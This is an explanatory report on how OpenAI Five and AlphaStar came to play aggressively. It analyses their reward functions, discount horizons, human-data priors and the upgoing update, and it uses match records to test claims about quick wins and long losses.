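# Aggressive strategies and imposed action limits in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

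## The two games, the two agents and what counts as risk

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are programs that learned to play competitive video games at the level of top human players. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II. Their best-known results date from 2019. Both programs became known for attacking early and for taking fights that human experts would decline. Both developers limited how quickly their programs could react or act.

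People still propose holding machines to human speed. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Musk proposed in November 2025 that the AI model Grok 5 play the best human team at League of Legends, a game much like Dota 2, in 2026. The model would watch the monitor through a camera, and its reaction times and clicking speed would be limited to human levels. No report of the match seems to have followed.

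### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five play against each other on a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own special abilities. The teams' bases lie in opposite corners, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a large building inside the enemy base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Towers along the lanes shoot at intruders, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes in a constant stream. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger.

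A hero who dies loses some gold and leaves the team a player short until a timer runs down and the hero returns at the home base. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and heroes become far stronger over that time. A hero who struggles to kill a single creep at the start may kill a whole group with one stroke at the end. So a team is always choosing between collecting gold for later and fighting now.

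Professionals usually play StarCraft II one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to make more workers, more buildings and an army that can grow to hundreds of units. A player with no buildings left loses. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units from moment to moment in a fight "micro".

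Resources spent on soldiers in the first minutes cannot be spent on workers, so an early attack, or rush, reduces the attacker's future income, and a rush that fails usually leaves the attacker behind. The defender also takes a risk. They cannot see the enemy's preparations without sending a unit to scout, and a player who skips defences to build up the economy is betting that no rush is coming. Each plan beats some plans and loses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single strategy is best.

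### How the agents learned

Both programs learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In both programs it is a large neural network that takes in what the agent has observed so far in the game and outputs a probability for each available action. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one for each hero.

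Along with the policy, training produces a value function, which estimates the future reward from the current position. If an attack brings more reward than the value function predicted, training makes that attack more likely in similar positions. If it brings less, training makes it less likely, without labeling any move as bold or reckless in either case.

The opponents came mostly from self-play, in which an agent plays against current and past copies of itself. OpenAI Five started from random play and met its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. Self-play provides unlimited opponents of about the right strength, but the agent learns which risks succeed against those opponents, and people may punish different ones. OpenAI (2018) reports that its first Dota agent, which played one-on-one games, beat other programs in March 2017 and then "got confused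 against humans". It began to beat people after the developers randomised the units' health, speed and other properties during training.

Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league, a pool of opponents. In its later form, the league included exploiters, agents trained to find strategies that beat particular opponents, even if those strategies were fragile. AlphaStar was rewarded mainly for the result of the game, while OpenAI Five also received a shaped reward, which gave extra points for intermediate events such as earning gold and kills.

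### Which version did what

The name OpenAI Five refers to several versions of an agent that changed over time. The version that OpenAI introduced in June 2018 was beating amateur teams under heavy restrictions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the training run behind the famous results, which ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Two months into that run, the agent lost both of its games against professionals at The International, the game's annual world championship, each after more than 45 minutes. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute and put the agent's total experience at about 45,000 years of play. OpenAI then retired the agent from competition.

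The victory over OG has two qualifications. Both teams chose from the 17 heroes the agent knew, out of the game's 117, and hand-written scripts bought the agent's items. To test whether the agent could beat strangers who were looking for weaknesses, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and 29 teams beat it at least once. The same method later produced a better agent, Rerun, which Berner and colleagues trained from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

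This report distinguishes two versions of AlphaStar. DeepMind presented the earlier one in January 2019, in *AlphaStar* (2019), after it had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in private matches the month before. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the later one, as does DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019).

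| | January 2019 version | October 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss only | all three, against all three |
| Maps | one | four |
| Sight | all visible units on the whole map at once | camera interface: full information only on the part of the map in view |
| Limit on actions | looser | tighter |
| Training in the league | 14 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | volunteers on the public server, who met it under anonymous accounts |
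| Result | 10–0, then one loss to MaNa by a prototype with a camera | a rating above 99.8% of ranked players |

The two results measure different things. TLO, who normally plays Zerg, was playing Protoss. The October agents won 61 of their 90 final games, a score that looks modest because the server matched them with strong opponents. Vinyals and colleagues point out that anonymous one-off games do not directly measure how easily a player could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. OpenAI's public trial came closer to testing this kind of exploitability.

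### Four things that "aggressive" can mean

People who call these agents aggressive may mean that the agents attack early in the game, act fast, accept a wide spread of outcomes, or accept bad bets. An agent can easily do one of these without doing the others.

Suppose a Dota team has just killed three of the five enemy heroes. It can attack a tower five against two during the next forty seconds or so, or it can go back to collecting gold and fight later, five against five. If attacking now leads to victory 80% of the time and waiting 65% of the time (the numbers are invented), the early attack is the safer choice because it cuts the chance of losing from 35% to 20%. Waiting is the bad bet, meaning a choice with a lower chance of winning than some other available choice.

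OpenAI Five did something similar in its first game against OG. About 18 minutes in, it killed three human heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and advanced, estimating its chance of winning at 95%. Because the estimate comes from the agent itself, it cannot prove that the advance was right, but it does show that the agent advanced when it rated its chances as high. OpenAI had noticed a similar habit in the June 2018 version, which grouped its heroes to take towers before the other side could organise a response.

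In a game that can only be won or lost, two plans with the same chance of winning have the same spread in their final results. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the chance of winning is p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the attack above and about 0.23 for waiting. High-variance play therefore has to mean a wide spread in something other than the final result, such as the size of the lead after a fight or the length of the game. Berner and colleagues seem to mean this when they call the agent's early style "risky", since it tended to produce either quick wins or long losses.

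High-variance play can be good play. Suppose a team is so far behind that steady play wins only 10% of the time. An ambush has a one in four chance of bringing the game level, which would give the team a 50% chance of winning. If the ambush fails, that chance is 2%. The team should try it, because its overall chance of winning would be 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 2% = 14%. A team with an 80% chance of winning should not try the same ambush, because success could add at most 20 percentage points, while failure could subtract far more.

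Speed is separate from appetite for risk, but it affects which risks are worth taking. Players measure it in actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player issues in a minute, and in reaction time, the delay between an event in the game and the first action that can respond to it. A human who sends a damaged unit into a fight may not manage to pull it out in time, while an agent with faster or more exact control may manage it nearly always. A fight that would be reckless for the human can therefore be sound for the agent. So when an expert sees an agent take a fight the expert would have declined, there are at least two possible explanations, poor judgment and better control, and the expert can't tell which is right from surprise alone.

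### Three ways of holding back

Holding back also takes more than one form. One is caution, where the agent avoids a risk because taking it would lower its chance of winning. As OpenAI Five improved, it learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind, which looks like this kind of caution. TLO said that the October AlphaStar "knows exactly when to engage or disengage". This is a professional's judgment of the games, but not an outsider's, because TLO was by then advising DeepMind and is an author of the AlphaStar paper. Such caution could come from training, since the agents were rewarded for winning.

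An imposed limit is a restriction on speed, reaction or sight that developers build into the agent's connection to the game. In AlphaStar, a software layer capped the rate of the agent's actions. An agent that issues few commands because of such a cap is not showing moderation, because the developers chose the limit. The limit can still shape what the agent learns, since the agent must decide which actions matter most when it can take only a few.

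The last kind, restraint beyond winning, means giving up some chance of victory, or an advantage that could be taken without risk, for the sake of something else. A strong chess player shows it by letting a beginner take back a blunder. In Dota 2, a team that is certain to win might show it by finishing the game at once when it could just as safely keep killing the same heroes each time they return. Even that would be weak evidence, because the team might also finish at once out of habit. On a recording, this restraint can look the same as ordinary caution, because the viewer sees only a retreat or an attack that never comes. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the agent could have made the other move and how that move would have affected its chances of winning.

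OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are an imperfect test of whether training on outcomes alone makes a more capable agent more careful. If being careful means making fewer bad bets, the answer is yes almost by definition, since an agent that makes fewer bad bets wins more, though it may well attack earlier and more often than a weaker one. It is far from obvious that such training also produces restraint beyond what winning requires, because a reward for winning gives no incentive for it. OpenAI Five was also rewarded for things other than winning, and AlphaStar's training penalised it for departing from the habits it had learned from human games, so some of the care or boldness in their play may have come from the developers' choices or from the people whose games AlphaStar copied.

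## What the rewards paid for, and what that implies about risk

Suppose an agent receives 1 point for a win and nothing otherwise. Its average reward over many games is then its chance of winning. The agent is risk-neutral about that chance, so it values a guaranteed 50% chance of winning the same as a coin flip between a 20% chance and an 80% chance. But it is not risk-neutral about gold, soldiers or territory, because its chance of winning doesn't rise in a straight line with any of them. An extra thousand gold matters a lot in a close game but hardly at all when one side has almost won.

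An invented curve makes this concrete. Let L be a team's lead in thousands of gold (negative if the team is behind), and let its chance of winning be

p(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/5)).

The team might face a fair gamble, such as a fight that it wins half the time. Its lead rises by 8 if it wins and falls by 8 if it loses.

| Lead before the fight | Chance of winning the game without the fight | After a successful fight | After a failed fight | Average with the fight |
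|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12% | 40% | 3% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| +10 | 88% | 97% | 60% | 79% |

The gamble nearly doubles the trailing team's chances of winning the game and lowers the leading team's by nine percentage points. On this curve, a team that is 10 ahead should take the fight only if it expects to win it at least 75% of the time, while a team that is 10 behind needs only a 25% chance.

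OpenAI Five more or less came to fight when it was ahead and hide when it was behind. The argument above might suggest that a well-trained agent would do the opposite, but it is compatible with this behavior because real fights are seldom fair gambles. The team with more gold has stronger heroes and wins most of its fights. If the leading team has an 85% chance of winning a fight, it should take the fight and the trailing team should avoid it.

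### What OpenAI Five earned points for

A game contains about 20,000 decisions for each hero, and a single win or loss at the end gives little information about which of them helped. That is why OpenAI Five had a shaped reward. Berner and colleagues chose the weights at the start of the project, from team members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are the main ones:

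| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy Ancient from full health to zero | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building inside the enemy base | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Earning 1,000 gold | 6 | the hero who earns it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | the hero who gains it |
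| Going from no health to full health, or the reverse | +2 or −2 | the hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, on top of the gold and experience | the killer |

*Dota Reward Function*, the OpenAI team's own note (dfarhi, 2018), explains that the number for a kill is negative because a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience. The correction reduces the total reward for a kill, but the total stays positive. So the developers toned down an incentive to hunt enemy heroes that the gold and experience rewards had created.

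Towers earn far more reward. Each of the five heroes receives 2.25 points for one of the outermost towers, or 11.25 for the team, as much as a hero would earn from 1,875 gold. Suppose that a hero dies in the attack and the killer collects 300 gold (an invented figure). The hero's team loses 1 point for the death, and the killer's side gains 1.2 (1.8 for the gold, minus the correction of 0.6), a swing of about 2.2 points, ignoring health and experience. By these weights, a team could lose several heroes to take one tower and still come out ahead, at least until the enemy used its advantage to strike back.

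Before giving the agent these points, the training program subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If each team earns 1,000 gold, the gains cancel. OpenAI wanted to rule out situations in which both sides profit, because two copies of the same agent in self-play could otherwise learn to collect gold side by side without fighting. The subtraction also gave the agent a reason to defend, since it lost points when an enemy took a tower.

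A setting called team spirit determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρ, the team's average is m, and team spirit is τ, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τm.

If a hero dies so that a teammate can escape and earn 600 gold, the dying hero's own reward is −1, the teammate's is 3.6, and the team's average is 0.52. At a team spirit of 0.3, where the training run began, the sacrifice brings the dying hero −0.54, so training discourages it. The reward becomes positive above a team spirit of about 0.66 and reaches +0.52 at 1, where the run ended. Some of the risks that OpenAI Five took with individual heroes may therefore have been sound for the team and reckless only when judged by the hero's own reward. The developers started with a low team spirit because a hero learns basic fighting skills more easily when its reward depends mainly on its own actions.

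A designer can add rewards without changing which strategy is best, roughly by scoring each position and rewarding the agent for the change in score, so that it loses the points it gained if the score falls back. OpenAI Five's rewards only partly worked this way. Heroes lost points when they lost health, but they kept the points for earning gold even after they spent or lost it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee that the best strategy stays the same does not apply to their reward. They think the agent's style of play was "likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but they did not measure by how much.

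### Some caution, written in by hand

The points for health did not rise evenly. If x is a hero's health as a fraction of its maximum, the score for it is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)^4) / 2,

which the reward then multiplies by 2. The curve is steep near death and flat near full health, as these losses show:

| Fall in health | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 100% to 75% | 0.25 |
| 75% to 50% | 0.31 |
| 50% to 25% | 0.50 |
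| 25% to 0% | 0.93, plus 1 for dying |

A hero loses about twice as much reward when it falls from half health to a quarter as when it loses its first quarter. dfarhi confirms that the team chose this formula to give health more weight when the hero is close to dying. They never tuned it after that.

A curve of this shape makes an agent averse to risk. If a hero at half health takes an even bet that leaves it at either 75% or 25%, its average health is unchanged, but its average score falls by about 0.1 points. So the designers wrote some caution into the reward, but not much. The hero would get the same 0.1 points for 16 gold, and a single creep is usually worth more than that.

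Enemy rewards are subtracted from the agent's own, so the same curve also rewards the agent when an enemy hero loses health. Taking the last quarter of that hero's health earns 0.93 points, compared with 0.25 for the first quarter. The formula therefore encourages the agent to finish off wounded enemies as strongly as it encourages it to protect its own wounded heroes. It is hard to say whether this made OpenAI Five more careful overall.

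### Early points, late points and the horizon

Most of the gold and kills come late in the game, when heroes are strongest. Without an adjustment, training would have concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the start of the game. Gold earned after ten minutes counts for 60% of its original value, after twenty minutes for 36% and after forty for 13%.

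The agent also discounted the future, counting a reward for less the longer it had to wait for it. Each decision covers 0.133 seconds, and a reward loses a tiny fraction of its weight with each one. If a reward keeps a share γ of its weight per step, and T now stands for the length of a step, the horizon is

H = T / (1 − γ).

A reward t seconds away keeps a weight of about e^(−t/H). Over the course of training, the developers raised H from 60 seconds to 840, or 14 minutes. Here is what that does to a reward ten minutes away:

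| Horizon | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.005% |
| 180 seconds | 4% |
| 840 seconds | 49% |

(In June 2018 OpenAI gave a figure of five minutes, but that was a half-life, the time after which a reward has lost half its weight, and it belonged to an earlier version. A horizon of 840 seconds corresponds to a half-life of nearly ten minutes.)

A fight might gain 3 points now but lose 8 points ten minutes later because the heroes were not collecting gold. The fight is worth about +2.7 points at a horizon of 180 seconds and about −0.9 at 840 seconds. An agent with a short horizon can therefore take such fights and be doing just what it is trained to do.

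An agent that gives more weight to distant rewards can still look aggressive if its team takes towers early, so a longer horizon doesn't always mean fewer attacks. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes the long horizon as shifting weight from kills and gold toward destroying towers and winning. Grouping up to attack a tower takes time that heroes could have spent earning gold, and OpenAI pointed to the agent's willingness to make that trade as a sign that it was planning ahead.

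To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained at 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tried, gave a higher win rate against the original agent, with diminishing returns. The last increase may not have mattered much, since Rerun only reached 360 seconds and still became stronger than the final OpenAI Five. These experiments measured strength, and the results don't include how often each version fought.

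Five minutes into a forty-minute game, a win is 35 minutes away. At a discount horizon of 840 seconds, the 5 points for winning keep 8% of their weight, or about 0.4 points per hero. The team would get the same reward for earning about 440 gold at that moment, if rewards are fully shared. Five minutes before the end, the 5 points weigh as much as about 17,000 gold. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the win has practically no direct weight in the opening.

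So in the early game OpenAI Five was mostly learning to collect gold, experience and towers faster than its opponent, and it was learning mainly to win only near the end. This affects the argument about gambling when behind, because points rise linearly with gold. A fair bet of 8,000 gold therefore leaves the expected points from gold unchanged whether the team is ahead or behind. The S-shaped curve that should make a leading team careful affects the expected reward only through the weight on winning, and indirectly through the later gold and towers that a lead makes possible.

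Discounting also creates an incentive for haste. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) describes the purpose of a discount as making agents prefer shorter solutions. Because of the subtraction, OpenAI Five loses 5 points for a defeat and gains 5 for a win. If nothing else counted, an agent with a horizon of 840 seconds would slightly prefer a 65% chance of winning in ten minutes to an 80% chance in twenty, with a loss in the remaining cases. An agent that only wanted to win would choose the 80% chance. A team that expects to lose has an incentive to prolong the game. Both incentives are consistent with the early agent's record of quick wins and long losses, but so is the simpler explanation that it could not recover from falling behind.

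### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues tested what the extra points did by removing them in a small experiment, where the agent received a reward only for the result of the game. They measured its strength with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time. The agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG.

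The agent that received no points for kills, gold or towers learned much more slowly than the agent with the full reward. From watching its games, the developers judged that it played less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights toward the end. An agent can therefore learn to fight as a group without those points. The weak opening is consistent with the idea that OpenAI Five's early aggression depended on them. But the two agents also had different horizons, one hour without the points and 180 seconds with them, and the description of the slower agent's style rests on impressions.

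An earlier experiment with the one-on-one agent had a similar outcome. When trained only on wins and losses, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI considered semi-professional level. OpenAI's best one-on-one agent reached 90.

### When points and wins came apart

While debugging a failed change to the agent's network, a member of the OpenAI team set 128 of its roughly 159 million learned parameters to zero. The altered agent unexpectedly won about 55% of its games against the original, while its shaped reward stayed about the same.

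The developers had once varied team spirit from game to game and used the 128 numbers to tell the agent the current setting. When they stopped varying it, the numbers became a fixed input with no information in it. Changing them at random should have made the agent worse, and it did in every direction the team tried except toward zero. They never found out why zero was special. Their explanation for why training missed the improvement is that training followed the shaped reward, which had hardly any room to improve in that direction.

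This is good evidence that the points and the chance of winning were different goals, even in a very strong agent. Berner and colleagues do not report whether the altered agent fought more or less than before, so the result is not evidence that the points made the agent too bold.

In StarCraft II, a badly chosen reward has made an agent too timid. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind and Blizzard's research tools for the game, offered developers the in-game score as an alternative to a reward for winning. The score adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. It falls when the player loses a unit but does not rise when the enemy loses one, so an attack risks points and earns none directly. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that an agent trained on this score, playing against a weak built-in opponent, could miss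 its best opportunity to win by not attacking the enemy's base. Subtracting enemy rewards, as OpenAI did, guards against this particular mistake.

Large swings in reward can also disrupt learning without changing the agent's intended goal. Divine Rapier is a valuable Dota 2 item that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by either team. Rerun's rating fell when it began using the item, and it resumed improving after the developers banned it. The developers suspect that the swings prevented Rerun from learning a reliable value function. The original OpenAI Five did not have this problem, perhaps because it encountered the item only after team spirit had reached 1. If the developers are right about the swings, training can steer an agent away from a gamble simply because the gamble makes everything else harder to learn.

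### AlphaStar's reward and the pull of human habits

AlphaStar's basic reward is much closer to the simple case. The agent receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. Leaving draws aside, its average reward is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, so maximising the average reward also maximises the chance of winning. Without a discount, a win after five minutes counts as much as a win after forty. Vinyals and colleagues left the discount out to reflect the true goal of winning.

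An undiscounted reward removes the built-in incentive for haste, but agents trained this way can still rush. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method at Tencent with far less computing power, keeping the undiscounted reward. In several attempts, their main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks. They suspect it had explored too few alternatives. If a rush is the best plan an agent has found against the opponents it meets, a pure reward for winning will favour it.

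AlphaStar's developers used human games to counter narrow play. Before many training games, the program picked a human replay and summarised the player's strategy as the first 20 units and buildings, in order, and a list of what else the player made. The main agents then earned extra rewards for staying close to that summary. For the build order, closeness was measured by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Each kind of extra reward was active only 25% of the time. Depending on the replay, the rewards could favour a rush or a slow build-up. On the public server, AlphaStar had no such summary to follow and chose its own strategy.

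AlphaStar also received a separate penalty throughout training. It had begun by imitating 971,000 human replays, and the developers kept a copy of the policy it had learned from them. Whenever the agent's probabilities for its next action differed from that copy's, it received a penalty that grew with the difference, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This gave the agent a human prior, a constant bias toward the habits of the people in the replays, who ranked in the top 22% of players.

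The penalty discourages departures from human play, whether they are more aggressive or more cautious. It discourages an agent from attacking every time in a position where people rarely attack, and from always staying home where they usually attack. AlphaStar therefore had to win noticeably more with an unusual gamble before training would favour it.

In tests with a simplified version of the training, human data made a large difference to strength. The figures are Elo ratings, where a higher number means a stronger player:

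| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| none | 149 |
| imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| the same, plus the penalty | 1,400 |
| the same, plus points for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Vinyals and colleagues did not report how the agents without the penalty fought. It would be useful to know whether they fought more wildly or just played worse.

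### Does the "upgoing" update favour lucky gambles?

Another part of AlphaStar's training could affect how much risk it takes. In a game with thousands of actions, the usual comparison between result and prediction can penalize good actions for later mistakes. If an agent marches its army to the right place and then blunders in the fight, training would discourage the march as well as the blunder.

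Vinyals and colleagues added an "upgoing" update to deal with this. Write V(s) for the predicted reward from a position s, r for any reward received at a step, and G for the return the update uses to judge an action. At step t,

- G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1), if the agent's next action turns out at least as well as predicted;
- G(t) = r(t) + V(s(t+1)), otherwise.

The update then shifts the policy in proportion to G(t) − V(s(t)). The calculation follows the game for as long as things go as well as predicted or better. When something first goes worse than predicted, it stops and uses the prediction from just before. The idea comes from *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), which trained agents to reproduce their own past successes and found that this helped in tasks where good strategies are hard to discover.

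The upgoing return can't distinguish bad luck from a blunder. Suppose the game is even, so that V is 0, and the agent marches toward the enemy. The position is still even when it arrives. The agent then attacks, and the prediction is equally likely to rise to +0.6 or fall to −0.6. The upgoing return for the march is at least 0.6 if the fight goes well, but if it goes badly, the calculation stops at the prediction before the fight, which is 0. On average the march gets a return of at least 0.3, although it did not improve the agent's chance of winning. An agent that stayed home in an even, perfectly predictable game would get 0.

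So we can infer from the formula that the update, taken by itself, should favour earlier actions that lead into uncertain situations, such as the march. It shouldn't favour the decision to engage, because the drop to −0.6 follows directly from that decision and counts in full.

Research on other learning rules supports the general idea. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) showed that an agent's willingness to take risks changes when a designer distorts the difference between predicted and actual results before the agent learns from it. Ortega (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Mihatsch and Neuneier's older rule of this kind also produces risk-sensitive behavior. A closer parallel is *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018), which warns that agents that imitate their own successes can settle on inferior strategies. It recommends training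 a varied group of such agents, partly because at least one is then more likely to find the best choice in a game with random payoffs.

Several features of AlphaStar should weaken the effect. The developers used the upgoing update alongside a standard one, called V-trace, that does not discard worse-than-expected outcomes. They trained the value function separately, so the upgoing update's optimism did not carry over into its predictions. During training the value function could also see what the opponent saw. Walking into an army hidden in the fog is bad luck for the player, but a value function that can see the army will already have lowered its prediction. The remaining luck comes from the two players' unpredictable choices, and the human prior would limit some of its effect.

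Vinyals and colleagues have done part of the experiment that could settle the question. They trained agents with and without the upgoing update against a fixed set of opponents, and those with it won 82% of their games instead of 73%. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) also credits the update with helping AlphaStar to keep improving. But a stronger agent might take more uncertain fights or fewer, and nobody seems to have counted how many these agents took.

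## OpenAI Five: early group fights, low-health attacks and quick spending

Nobody seems to have counted the fights that OpenAI Five took and declined. Knowledge of its style comes mostly from players and commentators who watched it. Berner and colleagues call the style difficult to analyse rigorously, and their description broadly summarises human players' comments. Match lengths and the agent's own estimates of its chances of winning are firmer evidence, but there is little of it.

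### From seeking fights to choosing them

Early in training, OpenAI Five gathered its heroes for large group fights instead of collecting gold for later. If it got ahead, it won in under 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided those fights and collected gold, OpenAI Five could end up far behind. It had no way to catch up, so it lost, often after more than 45 minutes.

The June 2018 version also distributed gold in a way that suited short games. Human teams usually reserve most of their gold for a few core heroes and leave little for the supports, the heroes who assist them. OpenAI reported that its agent gave the supports a lot of gold and experience early, so that the team's damage peaked sooner and the team could press for a fast win. The agent also repeatedly gave up the lane safest for its own side in exchange for control of the enemy's safe lane, an aggressive trade that professionals had come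 to prefer a few years earlier. Blitz, a professional commentator, said he had learned it only after eight years of play.

The rules of these early games encouraged constant attack. In 2018, a Dota 2 team normally shared one courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes, and the enemy could kill it. Until August 2018, each of OpenAI Five's heroes had its own invulnerable courier. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), this "led Five to develop its signature high-pressure playstyle". The couriers kept delivering healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to leave and recover.

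If OpenAI is right, the early style was partly a sensible response to unusual rules. But the agent then trained with a single courier for almost eight months before it played OG, and commentators still saw constant attacks. Perhaps the style was good under both sets of rules, or perhaps the agent kept it from earlier training because the developers continued training the same network. Rerun, which learned from scratch with one courier, could help decide between these explanations, but Berner and colleagues report its strength, not its fighting style.

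The weakness of OpenAI Five's early style showed at The International in August 2018, where it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games and then lost them. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* describes a game against the Brazilian team paiN in which OpenAI Five scored more kills while its towers gradually fell. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explained that kills can be a misleading measure, because repeatedly killing poor support heroes brings in less than killing rich ones or destroying buildings. The Wire, an Indian news site, noted that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up, although the map is large and takes a long time to cross.

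A Reddit user asked the writer gwern whether the emphasis on the early game was a flaw or just good play, in *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a discussion of the games of 5 August. gwern allowed that it might be good play but suspected a flaw, because the training method should make very long-range planning hard to learn. Observers of the one game the agent lost that day reported that its heroes had no coherent plan in the middle and late stages. An agent that usually wins early also gets little practice at playing late, so the weakness could sustain itself.

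Later versions played more like people. They concentrated gold in their strongest heroes, applied pressure when they had a large lead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. Avoiding fights when behind is consistent with the argument that a trailing team gains from fair gambles, because fighting richer heroes is seldom a fair gamble.

### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage of the project, the agents tended to stay together in one lane and fight any opponent who came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would be better. The group earned points quickly but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. A hero who left to collect them would probably have weakened the group in its next fight, so the agents had little chance of discovering the better strategy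 through small changes.

The developers tried to discourage the habit with a penalty. At the start of each training game, the program assigned every hero to a random set of lanes. Until a randomly chosen time in the game, a hero lost 0.15 points for each second it spent in the wrong lane. Seven seconds in the wrong lane therefore carried about the same penalty as dying, which was one point.

Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without these assignments. They found little benefit from them and concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary. The comparison measured the agent's skill, so the penalty could still have changed how the heroes moved. It may also have been more useful when the developers introduced it. By June 2018, they were using it in a training run that started with a horizon of about 66 seconds, while their small experiments normally used 180. An agent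 that gives little weight to rewards more than two minutes away has more reason to stay with the group and take the rewards immediately available.

### Were the wins quick and the losses long?

Berner and colleagues list the length of each major match against skilled players, so readers can check the pattern they describe. There were 20 such games from August 2018 to April 2019. An "s" marks the games where they record that the human team surrendered.

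| Date | Opponent | Wins for OpenAI Five | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | commentators and former professionals | 21:38 s, 24:56 s | 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17:00 s | 38:55, 48:46 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN, then a team of Chinese stars | none | 52:29, 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 31:33, 48:16, 48:57 | none |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29 s, 25:08 s, 25:30 s, 27:36 s | none |
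| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 28:16, 31:33 | none |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 20:51, 38:18 | none |

The median win lasted 25:30 and the median loss 45:44. In August 2018, every win took less than 25 minutes and every loss took more than 35.

Surrenders exaggerate the difference, because seven of the 15 wins ended when the humans gave up, while OpenAI Five never surrendered. In the third game of 5 August, the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reports that the agent's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before the game began and never rose above 17%, but that the agent played on for almost 36 minutes. A human team might well have given up much sooner.

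Among the eight wins without a recorded surrender, the median rises to 31:33, which still leaves a gap of 14 minutes. That exact time is listed for two of the eight and for a win in June 2018, so there may be a copying error. Even this group may include a surrender, because the gaming site Player.One reports that OG conceded its first game.

The other difficulty is that all five losses come from August 2018. The agent, the opponents, the courier rules and the game itself changed afterwards, so comparing all the wins with all the losses partly means comparing later versions with earlier ones. The August games fit the description of the early style well, but there are only eight of them. The two wins over Team Lithium after more than 48 minutes show that the agent could win long games by October, but not that it could recover from a bad start, since it may have been ahead for most of the time.

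Opponents also needed time to get used to the style. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technical chief, wrote that the agent won its first game against Team Secret while Secret "adjusted to Five's playstyle". Secret then won the next two. Surprise may therefore have contributed to some of the quick wins.

### Attacking with a nearly dead hero

Human players are often cautious when their hero is low on health. The final OpenAI Five attacked more readily in that situation, and Berner and colleagues thought it was very good at judging when the risk was worth taking. They give no figures for how often these attacks succeeded.

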